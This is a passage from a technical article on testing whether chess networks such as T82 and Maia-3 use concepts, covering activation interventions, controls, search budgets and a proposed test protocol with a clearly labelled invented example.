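The score's reduction for changes to other moves also makes it less suitable for testing concepts. If a pin matters because it makes a competing move worse, the network still uses the pin in choosing. Suppose three moves have values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Lowering the best move's value by 1 gives a score of 0.38, while raising the second-best move's value by 1 gives 0.29. Both changes reverse the gap between the two moves by the same amount, so ΔG is the same for both.

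ΔG has its own weaknesses. A push that adds the concept to every position also adds it to positions where the move has just removed it. If the network responds to the push equally in all of them, the differences cancel and ΔG misses a concept that the network uses. It is safer to remove the concept's contribution:

**h′** = **h** − (**d̂** · **h** − m) **d̂**

In this formula, **d̂** is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and m is the average of **d̂** · **h** over positions without the concept. Those positions therefore change little, and positions that contain the concept change more.

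ΔG can also be nonzero only because v flattens near its limits. Leaving draws aside, suppose the value head's internal scores for two moves are 0 and 3, and an intervention adds 0.5 to both. The first move's value rises from 0 to 0.24, but the second's rises only from 0.91 to 0.94. The gap shrinks by about 0.21 even though both internal scores rose equally, so researchers should also compare the scores before the softmax. ΔG also uses only the value head, so it cannot detect a concept that affects only the policy.

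### Why a real use may not show

A network may carry the same information along several routes, so blocking one may have little effect. In T82, cutting L12H12's look-ahead connection alone produced only about two-thirds of the displacements that occurred when L13H3's was cut too.

An intervention may also come too late to show that a concept is used. When Sandmann and colleagues replaced the activations on the target square of the player's second move, the effect faded after layer 11 because the information had already moved to the first move's target square. Testing only the second move's target square at layer 13 would suggest that the network does not use the second move.

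Removing one direction does not necessarily remove the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson summarise work on language models in which researchers deleted everything a linear probe could read about a property, and later layers recovered some of it. They also trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild the board from them. During training, a linear probe on those numbers became less accurate at detecting White's queen, even though the rebuilt board showed that the numbers still contained that information.

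A null result is stronger evidence that the network does not use a concept if researchers intervene on several layers or components together, then fit a new probe at a later layer to check that the concept is gone. The new probe should be able to detect nonlinear patterns.

### Why an effect may not show use

A strong push can change an output by disrupting the network. T82 rescales its activations after each step, so a large push also shrinks the activations that were already there. If a push is at right angles to the activations and half as long, it increases the total length by a factor of √1.25, and rescaling to the old length shrinks the original activations to about 89% of their size. A push 1.5 times as long as the activations, the largest that Sandmann and colleagues tried, would shrink them to about 55%. These estimates ignore what the next layer adds, but they show that steering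 towards one concept can weaken all the others.

Random pushes of the same length cause the same shrinkage, so they control for it. It also helps to keep **d̂** · **h** within its range in real positions. Even then, removing a probe's direction can damage other useful information, because the probe may rely on features that only correlate with the concept.

Board edits can create unnatural inputs too. Sandmann and colleagues combined each altered position with the move history of the original, although no legal move connects the two. They found the same overall pattern when they filled the whole history with the current position and when they used a version of T82 that ignores history.

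An attention head in Maia-3 that researchers first took for a fork detector shows why related concepts make good controls. Removing it lowered the scores of knight forks by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in its layer changed them by at most 0.14. Random controls would not have weakened this result. But *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* reports that removing the head raised the scores of pawn forks by 0.10, so the head had almost no effect on the same tactic with another piece. Removing it also raised the scores of pointless quiet knight moves by 0.78. These were all policy scores, so the head's effect on the evaluation remains unknown.

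### Reading goals from value estimates

Training fits the value head to game results, so a concept that raises the value estimate v is one that the head uses to predict winning. This does not establish that the agent is trying to achieve the concept. The agent may not pursue it for its own sake, or may not pursue it at all, as when a trained actor-critic agent chooses actions from its policy alone.

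The value estimate also depends on how the agent is likely to play. Even in puzzles that T82's policy solves, the value head assigns some probability to losing, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to the losing moves the policy might still play. A low estimate can thus reflect expected mistakes and is not a sign that the agent wants to avoid the position.

Move preferences can also mislead. A preference that disappears with more search looks more like a habit than a goal. T82's preference for safe moves in forgotten puzzles is an example.

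A trade-off would be better evidence that the agent uses a concept. Researchers could test the agent in positions where it can keep both bishops only by giving up a pawn, then vary how much it must give up and see when its choice changes. This requires value differences or played moves, since the evaluation of a single position does not show what the agent would give up.

A choice that persists in a long search may still rest on a wrong forecast. One of Pálsson and Björnsson's networks never saw a knight-pair advantage in training and overvalued the second knight. It had the same training objective as the other networks. An engine using this network would probably try to keep both knights even in a long search, because the same error would affect evaluations throughout the tree.

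### A test protocol

No published study has measured all four outputs for the same concept intervention. The procedure below would do so, and most of its controls come from the studies above.

1. Fix the concept direction before looking at the test results, using labelled positions and neither output. For a concept that belongs to one player, fit one direction for when that player is to move and another for when the opponent is.
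2. Choose the strength on a separate half of the positions, within the range found in real games. Report weaker and stronger settings too.
3. Repeat the intervention with at least 50 random directions and several related concepts, including the same idea with a different piece.
4. Select positions in which the two best moves are within 0.05 in value and only one of them deals with the concept. As a comparison set, use positions where the concept is present and equally unaffected by both moves.
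5. Report v, the change in the value gap, the log ratio of the two moves' probabilities together with the flip rate, and the played move.
6. Search with budgets such as 1, 32, 128, 800 and 2,048 nodes, with random noise and early stopping switched off. At each budget, run the four combinations of original and altered priors and values.

The comparison set helps distinguish the concept's effect on evaluation from its effect on move choice. If the network uses the concept normally, the intervention should change v in both sets, but it should change the value gap only in positions where one move deals with the concept.

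A one-node search should reproduce the policy's top move, so comparing the two checks the software. When Sandmann and colleagues compared Leela's engine with their own implementation, the top moves agreed in at least 99.58% of puzzles. In the remaining puzzles, the probabilities of the two leading moves were within 0.0034 of each other. Changes in the top move at such small margins may be rounding errors and should not count.

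The number of positions matters too. If control pushes flip 8% of moves, a sample of 400 positions gives that rate a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A concept push that flips 10% of moves would be hard to distinguish from the control with that sample.

### An invented example: a weak back rank

White's back rank is weak if White's own pawns shut in the king, so that a Black rook or queen that reaches the first rank could give checkmate. Suppose White can either capture a pawn (move A) or advance the h-pawn one square to give the king an escape (move B), and the network prefers B. Researchers remove the network's representation of the weakness, which should make A more attractive, since the network no longer represents the problem that B solves. As a control, they remove the representation of a related concept, missing pawns in front of the king.

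| Output | Before | After | Change | Typical random change | Change from related concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (v) | 0.13 | 0.20 | +0.07 | 0.01 | +0.05 |
| Value of B minus value of A | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| log(p_B / p_A) | 1.10 | 0.41 | −0.68 | 0.15 | −0.20 |

The intervention changes the evaluation seven times as much as a random push does, but intervening on the related concept changes it nearly as much. The value gap is better evidence, because the intervention changes it five times as much as either control does. In the policy, the probability of B falls from 66% to 53% and that of A rises from 22% to 35%. B is still the top move, so a count of top-move changes would not include this shift.

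The played moves are calculated from the crossover formula with c = 2, assuming that A and B together receive 88% of the visits and that the values stay fixed during the search.

| Outputs altered | 1 node | 128 nodes | 800 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B | B |
| Priors only | B | B | B | B |
| Values only | B | B | B | A |
| Priors and values | B | B | A | A |

With both outputs altered, the move changes after about 186 visits. With only the values altered, it would change after about 1,111, because the original priors favour B more strongly. With only the priors altered, it never changes. At 800 nodes, the engine therefore switches to A only when both outputs are altered, so altering one output at a time would show no change in the move.

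The results for this position support the claim that the network uses back-rank weakness to compare moves and that the engine uses it in play when the search is long enough. The claim about v is weaker because of the related concept. A claim about the concept in general would need the same pattern across the whole set of positions.

The table below lists the conclusion that each pattern of results would justify. "Yes" means that intervening on the concept changed the output clearly more than both the random and the related controls did, in positions where the concept should decide between two close moves.

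| Evaluation | Value gap | Policy | Played move | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The concept is used in evaluation, move preference and play, at the budgets tested. |
| Yes | No | No | No | It is used in evaluation, with an effect that the moves share. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Only at large budgets | It is used in evaluation, and in play through the value head. |
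| Yes | Yes | No | No | It is used in comparing positions, but the gap is too small or the search too short to change the move. |
| No | Yes | Any | Any | It is used in comparing moves. The effects on the overall evaluation may cancel, or the value head may miss the concept before the move. |
| No | No | Yes | Only at small budgets | It is used in move preference, and the search corrects or outweighs the effect. |
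| No | No | Yes | At all budgets | It is used in move preference and play, probably to choose between moves of nearly equal value. |
| No | No | No | Yes | The effect arises deeper in the tree or comes from the search. A constant shift in v should be tested before making any claim about the concept. |
| No | No | No | No | There is no evidence of use at this layer and strength. Other routes may still carry the concept. |
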